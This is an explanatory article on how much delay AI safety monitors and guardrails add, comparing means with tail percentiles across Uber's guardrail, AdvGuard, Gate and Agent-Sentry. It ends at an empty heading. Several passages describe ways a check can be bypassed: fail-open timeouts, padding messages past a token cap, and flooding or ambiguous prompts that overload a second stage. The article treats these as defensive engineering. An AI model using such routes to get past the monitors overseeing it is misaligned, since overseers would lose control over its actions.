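# Latency overhead of AI safety monitors: averages, tail percentiles and sandbox cold starts

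## Percentiles, averages and the delay a safety check adds

Latency overhead is the extra time a request to an AI system takes because of its safety layer, which consists of safety monitors and sandboxes. A safety monitor uses fixed rules, a trained classifier or another language model to check the system's inputs, outputs or actions for harm or policy breaches. A monitor that can also block or change what it checks is called a guardrail. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent, a language model that acts through software tools, runs its code.

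An average is the simplest way to state the overhead, but it can hide how long the slowest requests wait. Engineers of large web services faced this problem years before language models had guardrails, and most of the arithmetic below comes from them.

### Where the checks sit

A check adds delay only if something has to wait for it. The critical path is the chain of steps that must finish before the user or the agent can continue, and a check's position determines how much of its running time is on that path.

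*Guardrails and human review*, part of OpenAI's documentation for building agents, describes three positions for automatic checks. Input guardrails screen the user's request before the main model runs, output guardrails inspect the final answer before it leaves the system, and tool guardrails check the arguments or results of a tool call. An input guardrail can also run in parallel with the model, in which case it delays the reply only if it finishes after the model. However, if the guardrail blocks the request, the model may already have done wasted or risky work. OpenAI therefore recommends finishing the check before the main agent starts when starting the agent is too costly or dangerous.

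Some monitors, usually called probes, are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations while it runs. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), which proposes a separate, screen-first guard, puts the mean delay of probes at roughly 45 to 90 ms, compared with roughly 200 to 600 ms for language-model guards with 7 to 70 billion parameters. However, a probe depends on the particular model it reads and has to wait until that model has processed the prompt.

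Agents use sandboxes when they make tool calls. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* describes a sandbox as a Unix-like environment with its own filesystem, shell and controlled access to outside systems. In Cloudflare's version, the model gets a tool that runs commands in a separate virtual machine, where code cannot read the agent's stored data or environment variables. The delay therefore comes when the agent first tries to run something, and it is longest on a cold start, when the request has to wait for a new sandbox.

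### Mean, median and the high percentiles

Suppose a guardrail handles twenty requests and adds the following delays, in milliseconds, in order of length:

18, 18, 19, 19, 19, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 21, 21, 21, 22, 22, 60, 400

The mean is the sum divided by the count, or 820 / 20 = 41 ms. The median, or P50, is the middle of the list, 20 ms. P95 is the time within which 95% of requests finish, here nineteen of the twenty, so it is 60 ms. For P99, 99% of twenty is 19.8, which rounds up to all twenty requests, so it is 400 ms. Tail latency is the delay of the slowest few per cent of requests, which engineers usually measure at P95 or above.

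The mean is longer than eighteen of the twenty delays, so it is a poor description of a typical request. It is also a poor description of a slow one. If the slowest request had taken 4,000 ms, the mean would be 221 ms, while the median and P95 would stay exactly where they were. (On a list this short even P95 depends on convention. The default formula in NIST's *PERCENTILE*, a reference page of the US standards institute, interpolates between neighbouring values and gives 383 ms instead of 60.)

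*Reflex-Guard* (2026), which screens prompts with a sentence-embedding model and a small classifier, reports measured delays with the same skew. With logistic regression as the classifier, the median delay was 40.85 ms, the mean was 53.17 ms (about 30% higher) and P99 was 325.80 ms (about eight times the median). A mean well above the median is usually the first sign that a minority of requests are slow, but it doesn't distinguish many slightly slow requests from a few very slow ones.

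Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter from the company's book on running large services, gives an example in which a typical request takes about 50 ms and 5% of requests take twenty times as long. The latency of the slow requests changed considerably over the day, but an alarm based on the average would have shown no change. Google suggests using the median for the typical case and P99 or P99.9 for a plausible worst case.

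### The two-path rule

Safety layers often have a fast path and a slow one. For example, a quick check may decide most requests and pass the rest to a slower check, or most tool calls may use a sandbox that is already running while a few wait for a new one to start. Two formulas describe how this split affects latency statistics.

Let the fast path take time f, and let a share s of requests take longer by D. The mean is then

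(1 − s) × f + s × (f + D) = f + s × D.

So the mean rises smoothly, by s times the extra delay D, whereas a percentile can jump. If all requests are sorted from fastest to slowest, the fast ones fill the first 1 − s of the list. Percentile p, written as a fraction, is the delay at position p in that list. It stays at f while s is at most 1 − p and jumps to f + D once s exceeds that. P95 therefore jumps when more than 5% of requests are slow, and P99 when more than 1% are.

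If a fast path takes 20 ms, a slow path takes 500 ms and 4% of requests take the slow path, the mean is 39.2 ms and P95 is 20 ms. If 6% take the slow path, the mean rises by less than 10 ms, to 48.8 ms, but P95 rises twenty-five-fold, to 500 ms. If the share stays at 4% and the slow path's extra delay grows tenfold, from 480 ms to 4,800 ms, the mean rises to 212 ms but P95 is still 20 ms. A low P95 therefore shows that at most 5% of requests take the slow path, but not how slow that path is.

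In practice, latency also varies among fast-path requests, and the slow requests shift the overall P95 to a slightly higher percentile of the fast ones. If 4% of requests take the slow path, the overall P95 is about the 99th percentile of the fast requests alone (95/96, or 98.96%). The P95 still jumps at the threshold, provided the slow requests all take longer than the fast ones.

An operator still needs the mean to decide how many guardrail servers to rent. In *Is the Mean Really Useless?*, Brooker (2017), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes a server that handles one request at a time, 99% of them in 1 ms and 1% in one second. The mean of 10.99 ms hides the slow 1%, but it gives the server's capacity, about 91 requests per second, which no percentile does. Brooker also cites Little's law, under which the average number of requests in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied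 by the average time each one spends there. The law does not hold if a percentile is used in place of the average time.

Even then the tail matters, because slow requests occupy servers for longer. In *Lorenz and Little*, Brooker (2026) gives an invented latency distribution with a median of 10 ms and a P99 of 10 seconds. He calculates that requests at or above P99 contribute about 52% of the mean, so they make up about half of the requests in progress at any moment. He adds, from experience and without giving data, that shares above half are not unusual in real services.

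*Meet Alice. Alice is impatient* (Brooker, 2026) makes the stronger claim that people experience a longer average wait than the operator measures, because a long delay takes up more of their time than a short one. It gives the experienced average as E[X²] / (2E[X]), where X is the delay. For a check that takes 20 ms with a 1% chance of 500 ms, the ordinary mean is 24.8 ms and this formula gives 58 ms. The formula describes the time still to wait for someone who arrives at a random moment during a delay. That fits a client that keeps calling during an outage better than it fits a person who sends one prompt and waits for one answer, for whom the ordinary distribution is the right one.

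### Checks in a row

When an agent's request passes through several checks in series, a designer can add up their mean delays to get the mean total delay, but can't add up percentiles in the same way.

Suppose a request passes through ten checks in series, each of which takes 20 ms but has an independent 1% chance of taking 500 ms instead. Each check has a P95 of 20 ms, so the ten P95s add up to 200 ms. The mean is 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 500 = 24.8 ms for one check and 248 ms for the chain. The chance that a request meets no slow check is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4%. The other 9.6% of requests meet at least one. Most of those meet exactly one and take 9 × 20 + 500 = 680 ms in total. Since 9.6% is more than 5%, the chain's P95 is 680 ms, more than three times the sum of the individual P95s.

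Adding percentiles can also overestimate the total delay. *MSARS* (2024), on allocating resources among the small services that make up a web application, notes that average response times add across stages and tail latencies do not. *LSRAM* (2024), on the same problem, states that the sum of the stages' tail latencies exceeds the tail latency of the whole, so designers who budget by the sum waste resources. The ten checks show this at P99.5, where each check takes 500 ms and the sum is 5,000 ms, but the chain's own P99.5 is still 680 ms.

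Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Analytically-Driven Resource Management for Cloud-Native Microservices*, prove that a sum of stage percentiles is an upper bound on the chain's percentile if the percentages of requests above each stage's percentile add up to no more than the percentage above the chain's. For instance, adding the P99.5s of two stages gives an upper bound on their combined P99, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The theorem holds whether or not the stages are independent, but this generality makes the bound loose. For the P95 of the ten checks, an even split uses the P99.5 of each check and gives 5,000 ms. The best split uses the P99 of five checks and the maximum of the other five, which lowers the bound to 2,600 ms, still nearly four times the true value.

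Whether the slow moments coincide matters a great deal. When Abbi (2016), in *Does percentile metrics follow the rules of summations?*, put the question to a forum of performance engineers, Gil Tene replied that the parts of a real system are never close to independent. A glitch on a shared machine slows several steps at once. A cache does the opposite, since a first step that has to fetch the data spares the later steps the trouble. (A sandbox that starts on the first tool call and stays up for the rest has the same effect.) Here are the ten checks again, with each check's own behaviour unchanged:

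| How slow checks fall | Requests meeting a slow check | Mean | P95 | P99.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never two in one request | 10% | 248 ms | 680 ms | 680 ms |
| Independently | 9.6% | 248 ms | 680 ms | 1,160 ms |
| All ten together | 1% | 248 ms | 200 ms | 5,000 ms |

The mean is the same in every row. The figures for the individual checks don't determine the other columns, so the chain needs its own end-to-end measurement.

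*Tail Scale*, a July 2026 essay that accompanies a small simulator, argues that variance is the problem for parallel calls, while mean latency is the problem for serial chains, because slow calls in a chain average out. In its example, fifteen serial calls of 80 ms each take 1.2 seconds and miss a 250 ms target, even though no single call is slow. This is right for very long chains. A thousand of the checks above would take 24.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 seconds. But ten checks are too few for the averaging to help. They take 248 ms on average, which just meets the target, but nearly one request in ten takes 680 ms or more.

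### Checks side by side

Running the ten checks at the same time cuts the mean delay from 248 ms to about 66 ms, because a request then waits only for the slowest check. The share of requests that meet a slow check stays at 9.6%, and P95 is 500 ms.

In *The Tail at Scale*, Dean and Barroso (2013) show how rare slow responses affect large systems. They consider a server that typically responds in 10 ms but takes a second or more once in a hundred requests. If a user's request needs answers from 100 such servers in parallel, 63% of user requests take more than a second, because the chance that all 100 servers respond quickly is 0.99 to the hundredth power, about 37%. Even if only one response in 10,000 is slow, almost one in five user requests that need 2,000 servers will be slow.

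They also measured a real Google service of this shape, in which a root server sends each request through intermediate servers to a very large number of "leaf" servers:

| What the root server waits for | Median | P95 | P99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One randomly chosen leaf | 1 ms | 5 ms | 10 ms |
| 95% of the leaves | 12 ms | 32 ms | 70 ms |
| All of the leaves | 40 ms | 87 ms | 140 ms |

Half of the 140 ms at P99 comes from waiting for the last 5% of leaves to respond. The median rises proportionally more than P99, from 1 ms to 40 ms, so a typical request now includes a delay that is rare for any single leaf.

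An agent that works for an hour can easily trigger dozens of checks, although no safety layer described so far calls thousands of servers. The chance of meeting at least one slow check is the same whether the checks run in parallel or in sequence. For 95% of fifty-step runs to meet no slow check, each check has to be fast about 99.9% of the time. *Agar* (Deshpande, Yadwadkar and Arun, 2026) gives the same figure for fifty prediction models that must all be right together. A vendor's P95 for a single check doesn't measure latency that far into the tail.

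Dean and Barroso trace slow responses to causes such as shared processors, background jobs, queues and the periodic clearing of memory. Since these have little to do with the request, a second copy sent to another server will often finish sooner. In one Google benchmark, sending a backup request after 10 ms cut P99.9 latency from 1,800 ms to 74 ms and added only 2% more requests. For guardrails, backup requests should help when the delay comes from interference or queues on a single server. They won't help when a check is slow because the prompt is long, since the second copy is just as long.

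### Late verdicts

How much a slow tail matters depends on what happens while the verdict is pending. In an interactive system such as a chat assistant, longer delays annoy users more. Dean and Barroso say a system feels fluid when it responds in under 100 ms. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) aims for less than 100 ms at P90 for each guardrail call, a target set as a fixed fraction of the whole application's response time. Variation matters too, and Google cites user studies in which people preferred a slightly slower system to one with highly variable response times. For bulk jobs that nobody is watching, Google suggests separate, looser targets. The operator of such jobs often needs only the mean.

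A web service such as Google's search engine can leave out advertisements or spelling corrections that do not arrive in time, and few users will mind. Guardrails lack this option, because leaving out a late safety verdict means letting an unchecked request or action through. For sensitive tool calls in cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed" if a review times out, which means that the action does not run. The slowest reviews then result in refused actions rather than longer delays.

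Systems that act in the physical world have a stricter time limit, because even a correct verdict is useless if it arrives after the vehicle has moved. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) describes guardrails for language models that exchange messages with vehicles and roadside equipment, and reports a P95 of 118 ms against a safety limit of 150 ms. The paper concludes that such checks can run without violating real-time requirements, but the figure shows only that at least 95% of verdicts arrived in time. It doesn't show how many of the remaining 5% took longer than 150 ms. The paper also calls 118 ms the "combined" P95 of four components. If that means the sum of four separate P95s, the true P95 of the chain could be higher, for the same reason as with the ten checks.

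When a safety check has a physical deadline, the most useful measure is the share of verdicts that miss it. Suppose one guardrail always takes 140 ms, and another takes 20 ms in 97% of cases and 400 ms in the other 3%. The second has a mean of 31 ms and a P95 of 20 ms, both far lower than the first's 140 ms. But if the limit is 150 ms, 3% of the second guardrail's verdicts arrive late, while the first is always on time.

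## Uber's guardrail: one classifier call under rising load

*Persona Guardrail*, a paper by Uber engineers, describes a guardrail for the company's customer-facing agents and reports how its delay changes with traffic. The guardrail checks each user message before the agent sees it and each finished reply before the user sees it. Both checks test whether the text falls within the agent's job, so that a ride-booking assistant, for example, doesn't give medical advice. Each check has to stop a bad message from going further, so neither can run in parallel with the agent, and the user waits for two guardrail calls per turn, either of which may be slow. The guardrail doesn't inspect the tool calls the agent makes between them.

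### Why reading the prompt is the main cost

Both checks use the same language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its prompt contains instructions, a description of what the agent may and may not do, and the message to check. It answers with a single token (a word or piece of a word) that means either "allow" or "block".

A language model first processes all the tokens of the prompt together, a phase called prefill, which also produces the first token of the answer. It then generates the remaining tokens one at a time, each with another pass through the model, in a phase called decoding. A guardrail that explained its verdict in 100 tokens would therefore need 99 passes after prefill. Uber's guardrail produces its verdict by the end of prefill, so its running time depends mainly on the number of prompt tokens and the computation each one takes.

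Uber reduced the computation per token by choosing Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters for each token. In Uber's comparison, its median delay was 95 ms, compared with 170 ms for Qwen3-8B, a smaller model that uses all its parameters for every token. Only Qwen2.5-3B was faster, at 81 ms, but it approved just 49 to 67% of legitimate requests, while Qwen3-30B-A3B approved 99 to 100%. Uber also tried a two-stage design, in which a quick similarity search handles the clear cases and the language model handles the rest, but considered it too complex to run.

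Fixed instructions and policy text at the start of each prompt make up about 93% of Uber's input tokens. To avoid processing this shared prefix again for every request, the serving software keeps the model's intermediate results for it in GPU memory and reuses them. If 930 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt are already in memory, the model has to process only the other 70. This works only if the request reaches a GPU that holds the right prefix. Since each agent has its own policy, a GPU that has not recently served that agent may have to process much more of the prompt, which would make the call slow.

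Uber therefore splits the serving system into two stages. A frontend on ordinary processors receives each request and picks a GPU worker that has the prefix in memory, and the worker runs the model. Uber can add frontends and workers independently. It calls this design "disaggregated", though the word usually refers to running prefill and decoding on separate hardware, as in *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026). That split would help Uber very little because its guardrail has almost nothing to decode.

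Uber says the new design cut the delay of a guardrail call by about 30% compared with its earlier general-purpose system. A 30% cut would only lower the 95 ms median in the model comparison to about 67 ms, which is still far above the medians of 19 to 25 ms in the load test below. The two tests must have differed in other ways, which Uber doesn't explain.

### The load test

For the load test, Uber sent between 5 and 50 requests a second to a single GPU. *Persona Guardrail* reports these delays for the model call alone:

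| | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 19.43 ms | 25.34 ms |
| P90 | 57.30 ms | 61.08 ms |
| P99 | 76.77 ms (at 5 requests a second) | 104.15 ms (at 50 requests a second) |

P90 is well over twice the median at every load. Even at 5 requests a second, few requests overlap and queues should be rare, so long prompts are a more likely cause than queueing. In a sample of 23,738 production prompts, 85.7% had fewer than 1,000 tokens and 2.1% exceeded the guardrail's limit of 4,096, which leaves 12.2% in between. If the load test used a similar mix, about one accepted prompt in eight had 1,000 tokens or more. P90 and P99 would then fall among these long prompts, and the median among the short ones.

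As traffic increased tenfold, P99 rose by 27 ms, while the median moved by only 6 ms. The simplest queueing model shows why the tail can grow first. It assumes that a server handles one request at a time, that requests arrive at random, and that their processing times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long) with mean S. If the server is busy for a share ρ of the time, a new request has to wait with probability ρ. The chance that it waits longer than t is ρ × e^(−(1 − ρ)t/S). Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for t gives the wait at percentile p:

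wait at p = S / (1 − ρ) × ln(ρ / (1 − p)), or zero if ρ is at most 1 − p.

This is the two-path rule again, with waiting as the slow path. The P99 wait starts to grow once the server is busy more than 1% of the time, the P90 wait at 10%, and the median wait only at 50%. With a mean processing time of 20 ms, the formula gives these waits, which come on top of the processing itself:

| Server busy | Mean wait | Median wait | P90 wait | P99 wait |
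| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2 ms | 0 ms | 0 ms | 51 ms |
| 30% | 9 ms | 0 ms | 31 ms | 97 ms |
| 60% | 30 ms | 9 ms | 90 ms | 205 ms |

Uber's delays grew much less than this, although its GPU was up to 65% busy. The model overstates the waits because a GPU can process several requests together and the limit on prompt length rules out the longest processing times. It also doesn't explain why P90 moved by only 4 ms, less than the median did.

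### What the token cap saves and costs

The frontend rejects any prompt of more than 4,096 tokens before a GPU starts work on it. This protects the other requests. For a single server with processing times X of any distribution, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the mean wait as

λ × E[X²] / (2(1 − ρ)),

where λ is the number of arrivals per unit of time. Because the formula squares the processing time, a few long requests can account for most of the waiting. Suppose ten requests arrive each second, of which 98% take 20 ms and 2% take 400 ms. The mean wait is then about 25 ms. If the server rejects the slow 2%, the mean wait for everyone else falls to 2.4 ms.

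*Cascade* (2026), a paper on scheduling language model requests, gives a small example of the same problem. Five requests arrive at a server that takes them in order. The first is long and does not fit into the free memory, so the server sits idle for four time units while the other four requests wait behind it. Only the long request meets its deadline.

Because of Uber's length cap, 2.1% of production prompts get no verdict from the model, and Uber does not say what happens to them. If the application refuses them, the cap may turn away more legitimate messages than the under 1% that Uber says the classifier rejects by mistake. If the application lets them through, anyone could avoid the check by padding a message past the cap.

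The load test's percentiles cover only prompts that fit under the cap. If rejected requests count as missing the latency target, the 2.1% rejected already exceeds the 1% of misses that a P99 target allows, so the guardrail could not meet any P99 target across all its traffic, however long the time limit, even with idle GPUs.

### What choosing P90 decides

In the load test, the guardrail met Uber's target of a P90 below 100 ms with almost 40 ms to spare. *Persona Guardrail* also reports that P99 crossed 100 ms at 30 requests a second. Both results are from the same GPU, so whether the guardrail passes at 50 requests a second depends on whether the target uses P90 or P99.

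For the operator, choosing between a P90 and a P99 target is largely a decision about how much hardware to buy. To serve 300 requests a second with P90 under 100 ms, Uber would need at most six GPUs, since each can handle at least 50 requests a second. Keeping P99 under 100 ms would take more than ten, since each would have to stay below 30. The additional GPUs would benefit only a small share of calls. At 50 requests a second per GPU, P99 was 104 ms, so probably only a little over 1% of calls took longer than 100 ms.

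However, a P90 target would also allow almost 10% of calls to take several seconds. As with physical deadlines, it is useful to also report the share of requests that meet the limit. *HetRoute Heterogeneous and Cost-aware Collaborative Routing Framework for Distributed Edge MoE Inference* (2026) reports this share for a system that spreads a language model over several machines. At 80 requests a second, the system's average delay was 236 ms, below its 300 ms target, but only 73% of requests met the target.

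Uber's figures exclude time spent on the network and in the application around the guardrail, so users wait longer than the figures suggest. This extra time can be large. Uber ruled out models from OpenAI and Anthropic because network and external server time kept them from consistently staying under 100 ms. Running its own model on servers it controls should reduce Uber's network time, but the load test results don't include that time. Bursts can also push the slowest calls past 100 ms, even though P99 at the average rate is below that, because a GPU that averages 25 requests a second will sometimes receive 50 in one second.

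### When the guardrail runs out of time

An application cannot wait indefinitely for a verdict, so its designer sets a timeout. If no verdict arrives by then, the application either fails closed and refuses the message, or fails open and lets it through unchecked. Slow calls can therefore cause the application to refuse harmless messages or let harmful ones through. Uber does not say which approach it uses or how long its timeout is.

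Suppose an application used Uber's guardrail with a timeout of 100 ms. Based on the load-test figures, fewer than 1% of calls would time out at 5 requests a second, and more than 1% would at 50. With a million calls a day at the higher rate, over 10,000 would time out, and the application would have to either let those messages through unchecked or refuse them.

In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, an agent can send the details of a planned tool call to an outside monitor, which allows or blocks the call. Microsoft's documentation page *External security provider* says the system fails open, meaning that if the monitor doesn't respond within one second, the agent treats the call as approved. Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real Time Security Controls for AI Agents* reported the same rule in September 2025. One second is almost ten times the highest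 P99 in Uber's load test, so a monitor as fast as Uber's should rarely time out. A monitor that writes out its reasoning before deciding could time out much more often.

Failing open is dangerous because an attacker can make timeouts more likely by sending long messages, choosing the busiest hours, or flooding the guardrail with requests. Even if only 1% of all calls time out, a much larger share of the attacker's may do so. Uber's token cap limits the use of long messages, but not the other two methods.

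Failing closed removes this way around the check, but a flood of requests can then make the agent refuse ordinary users. OpenAI's advice to fail closed is for sensitive tool calls in cybersecurity work, where one unchecked action can do more harm than many refusals. That may not be true for a chat assistant that only answers questions. At Uber, if a message gets past the input check, the output check can still block a bad reply, but it can't undo any action the agent has already taken through its tools.

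The timeout doesn't have to equal the latency target. Raising the timeout to one second while keeping the target at 100 ms doesn't affect calls that finish within 100 ms. Users wait longer for the slower calls, but most of those calls then return a verdict instead of timing out.

### Sending a second copy

Backup requests, also called hedged requests, are another way to get verdicts in time. Safety checks suit this method because running one twice changes nothing, unlike processing a payment twice. The extra load equals the share of calls still unanswered when the backup goes out.

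With Uber's delays at 50 requests a second, sending a backup whenever a call is still running after 61 ms (about P90) would add roughly 10% more calls. Each backup would have 39 ms to finish within the 100 ms total. Since the median call takes about 25 ms, more than half of the backups would finish in time if their delays were independent of the first copies' delays. But Uber's slow calls are probably those with long prompts, which a second copy doesn't speed up. If a prompt takes 70 ms to read, the first copy finishes after 70 ms and the backup would finish after 131 ms.

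Hedging can even slow calls down when all the GPUs are busy. More calls then pass the 61 ms mark, so the system sends more backups, which add to the load and delay further calls. An operator can prevent this by limiting backups to a fixed share of traffic, and can reduce wasted work by cancelling the slower copy once a verdict arrives. Because Uber's prompts share a prefix, the second GPU also needs the agent's policy text in memory. Otherwise, it has to process the whole prompt from the beginning.

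### AdvGuard: a similar P99 without the load

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports delays for AdvGuard, a guardrail that does more work per message. AdvGuard looks for users who try to extract an application's hidden instructions piece by piece. A small classifier first examines each query alone. AdvGuard then compares the query with earlier ones in the same session, links it to the most similar one if they are similar enough, and looks for unusually large groups of linked queries. Once a group has 30 queries, a second classifier can examine the pattern of links every ten queries.

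Over 1,000 consecutive queries, AdvGuard's mean delay was 33.0 ms, its P95 was 54.7 ms and its P99 was 98.9 ms. That P99 lies between the 77 and 104 ms of Uber's load test, but it depends on only the ten slowest queries, and AdvGuard's test did not include rising load. Maintaining the links between queries takes most of the time, with a median of 27 ms, compared with 8 ms for the first classifier. When Nayan and colleagues linked each query to three earlier ones instead of one, the delay roughly tripled.

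They also give percentiles for four components, which again can't be added to get the system's percentiles. The four P95s sum to 72 ms, well above the measured 55 ms, while the four P99s sum to 83 ms, below the measured 99 ms. Nayan and colleagues note that the components overlap in time and share cached results. The second classifier is not among the four, so its occasional runs may account for part of the tail.

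The paper plots AdvGuard's delay over the 1,000 queries to show that it doesn't slow down as a session gets longer, and finds the delay stable. However, each point is an average of 200 queries. If two of them had gone from 100 ms to 300 ms, the average would have risen by only 2 ms, so the plot can't show whether the tail grew.

AdvGuard's throughput is a more serious limit than its P99. It processed 21.9 queries a second, compared with 35 to 39 for two simpler guardrails that keep no history. If a single copy of AdvGuard running at 21.9 queries a second received 30, the load at which Uber's P99 crossed 100 ms, its queue would keep growing. AdvGuard keeps a separate history for each session, so an operator could split the traffic among several copies as long as each session stayed on one copy.

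## Gate and Agent-Sentry: cheap checks backed by a slow second stage

Uber considered a two-stage guardrail too complex to run, but other developers accept the complexity because it lets them use slow, thorough checks without running them on every request. A fast check examines every request, decides the clear cases, and passes only the uncertain ones to a slower check, usually a language model. The share it passes on is the escalation rate.

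If the fast check takes time f, the slow check takes a further D, and the escalation rate is s, the mean is f + s × D, as in the two-path rule. Running only the slow check would take D on every request, so two stages have the lower mean only if f is less than (1 − s) × D. With a 20 ms fast check, a 1,000 ms slow check and a 5% escalation rate, the mean is 70 ms instead of 1,000 ms.

A design that fails this test can still be worth using if it saves money. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested GuardChain, which screens prompts for jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its safety rules). Fixed text patterns catch the obvious cases. LightGBM, a classifier that runs on ordinary processors, decides most of the rest, and a small language model on a GPU handles the prompts that LightGBM leaves uncertain. On prompts like those in its training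 data, GuardChain averaged 32.8 ms, compared with 24.3 ms for the GPU model alone, because LightGBM takes about 49 ms. But LightGBM is cheaper to run. By the study's estimate, a million checks cost $2.77 with LightGBM and $6.80 with the GPU model.

### Gate's two groups of requests

Goehausen and Sousa (2026) assess their own detector, Gate, in *GATE AI*. Gate looks for prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in text that an AI system will read, such as an email or web page. About 90% of requests need only Gate's first stage, and the other 10% or so go on to a second analysis step. The mean delay is 104 ms. The median is 53 ms, P90 is 60 ms, P95 is 571 ms and P99 is 612 ms.

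These figures are enough to rebuild the mean. The escalated requests are the slowest 10%, and P95 lies in the middle of them, so 571 ms is their median. Taking 53 ms for the fast group and 571 ms for the slow group gives

0.9 × 53 + 0.1 × 571 = 104.8 ms,

which is within 1 ms of the reported mean.

Almost no request takes close to Gate's mean of 104 ms. Nine in ten finish within 60 ms. The slowest tenth cluster tightly around a median of 571 ms, and their 90th percentile (the P99 of all requests) is only 41 ms higher. If they spread about as far below their median as above it, nine in ten of them take more than 530 ms. The mean is about twice the delay of a fast request and less than a fifth that of a slow one. Goehausen and Sousa still rank Gate against rival detectors by its mean, although they note that the system has "no single representative latency".

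Gate's P90 is low only because the escalation rate is no higher than 10%. Here are estimates for other rates, with the delays of the two groups unchanged:

| Escalation rate | Mean | P90 | P95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 74 ms | under 60 ms | about 60 ms |
| 10% | 105 ms | 60 ms | 571 ms |
| 11% | 110 ms | about 530 ms | about 575 ms |
| 12% | 115 ms | about 540 ms | about 580 ms |

One more percentage point of escalation adds 5 ms to the mean and makes P90 almost nine times as long. Chance alone could produce such a change, because in a test of 1,000 requests with a true escalation rate of 10%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. About half of such tests would give a P90 near 60 ms, and the other half above 500 ms.

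Goehausen and Sousa don't say which requests they used to measure the 10% escalation rate. Judging by the error rates they report, nearly three-quarters of the prompts in their accuracy tests are attacks, a far higher share than in most real deployments. If attacks and harmless prompts escalate at different rates, a customer's escalation rate could be well above or below 10%.

Goehausen and Sousa calculated the latency figures rather than timing whole requests. They measured each stage separately under various loads on production hardware, then combined the stage times according to Gate's rules for escalating requests. All the machines were already running, so the figures leave out cold starts. They also leave out queues caused by bursts of traffic and network variation between data centres. Goehausen and Sousa say all three would lengthen the tail.

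Queues are a particular danger for a second stage because its load depends on the escalation rate as well as on total traffic. Suppose a single server processes escalated requests in 500 ms on average and is busy 40% of the time. In the simple queueing model used earlier for Uber's guardrail, the mean wait before processing is 0.33 seconds. If the escalation rate doubles, the server is busy 80% of the time and the mean wait rises to 2 seconds. An attacker could cause this by sending many ambiguous prompts, even if the total number of requests stayed the same.

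### Agent-Sentry: from actions to tasks

Gate checks one piece of text at a time, whereas an agent may need several checks to finish one task. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, describe a defence that examines each tool call by which an agent changes something, such as sending an email or making a payment. It has three layers:

- A classifier uses the order of the agent's tool calls and the source of each argument, such as the user's prompt or an email, to estimate the probability that the action is malicious. It allows the action if the probability is below 0.33, blocks it at 0.66 or above, and otherwise passes it on.
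- A lookup checks sensitive values, such as account numbers, against their sources and a list of values from earlier harmless runs. If a value is neither on the list nor from a source the system can verify, the action goes on to the last layer.
- A language model, the "judge", compares the action with the user's request and allows or blocks it.

The classifier and the lookup together add under 10 ms per task, while each call to the judge takes 1.2 seconds on average. Tasks average two actions, so judging every action would add 2.4 seconds. In tests on 5,380 recorded tasks, only 3.1% of actions reached the judge. The mean delay per task is therefore about 2 × 0.031 × 1.2 = 0.074 seconds, which matches the reported 0.073 seconds apart from rounding.

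This saving comes with little loss of accuracy. Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of harmless tasks and stopped 96.8% of attacks, compared with 98.0% and 95.4% for the judge alone. The judge's results depended heavily on its instructions. With a prompt that Sequeira and colleagues had not tuned, it allowed 82.0% of harmless tasks and stopped 75.5% of attacks.

However, the mean of 0.073 seconds doesn't describe the slow tasks. If a task has two actions and they escalate independently, the chance that neither reaches the judge is 0.969 × 0.969, or 93.9%. The other 6.1% of tasks meet the judge at least once. Since this is more than 5%, the P95 for a whole task is about 1.2 seconds, or sixteen times the mean. (Sequeira and colleagues report only the judge's average time. If its times vary widely, P95 could be somewhat lower, because it falls among the faster of the judged tasks.)

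The 3.1% combines seven agents with very different escalation rates. The table below gives estimates for four of them, again with two independent actions in every task and 1.2 seconds for each judge call:

| Agent | Actions judged | Tasks that meet the judge | Mean delay from the judge | P95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 1.0% | 2.0% | 24 ms | under 10 ms |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 2.3% | 4.5% | 55 ms | under 10 ms |
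| Workspace (email and calendar) | 2.6% | 5.1% | 62 ms | 1.2 s |
| Shopping | 15.0% | 27.8% | 360 ms | 1.2 s |

The Slack and Workspace agents' means differ by only 7 ms, but one has a P95 under 10 ms and the other's is over a second. Banking supplies almost a third of the recorded tasks, which keeps the overall escalation rate low. A company that deployed only the shopping agent would see almost five times the overall rate.

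Sequeira and colleagues also tested hand-written rules in place of the first-layer classifier. The rules run faster but are decisive much less often, so 31% of actions reach the judge. By the same calculation, 52% of tasks then reach the judge at least once, so even the median task waits more than a second.

These estimates assume that escalations are independent. If both actions in a task always escalated together, only 3.1% of tasks would reach the judge, and each would spend 2.4 seconds there. The mean would be the same, but P95 would fall below 10 ms. With partial overlap, P95 stays slow as long as the affected tasks average fewer than 1.24 judge calls each. Sequeira and colleagues probably counted actions rather than tasks when they reported that the first two layers leave 3.1% of tasks undecided, because the shares they give for each agent are identical to the shares of actions that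 reach the judge, for both versions of the first layer. If the figure did refer to tasks, it would imply complete overlap.

A wait of 1.2 seconds may not bother the user of an agent. In a comparison with other defences, an average task with Agent-Sentry took 4.30 seconds in total, so one judge call lengthens a task by a little over a quarter. The delay matters more if the surrounding system has a short timeout. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, for example, lets an action proceed if the monitor hasn't responded within one second. If a developer connected a monitor like Agent-Sentry to it, many of the actions sent to the judge would go ahead without a verdict, even though these are the hardest ones to decide with the fast layers.

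### How the uncertainty margin sets the escalation rate

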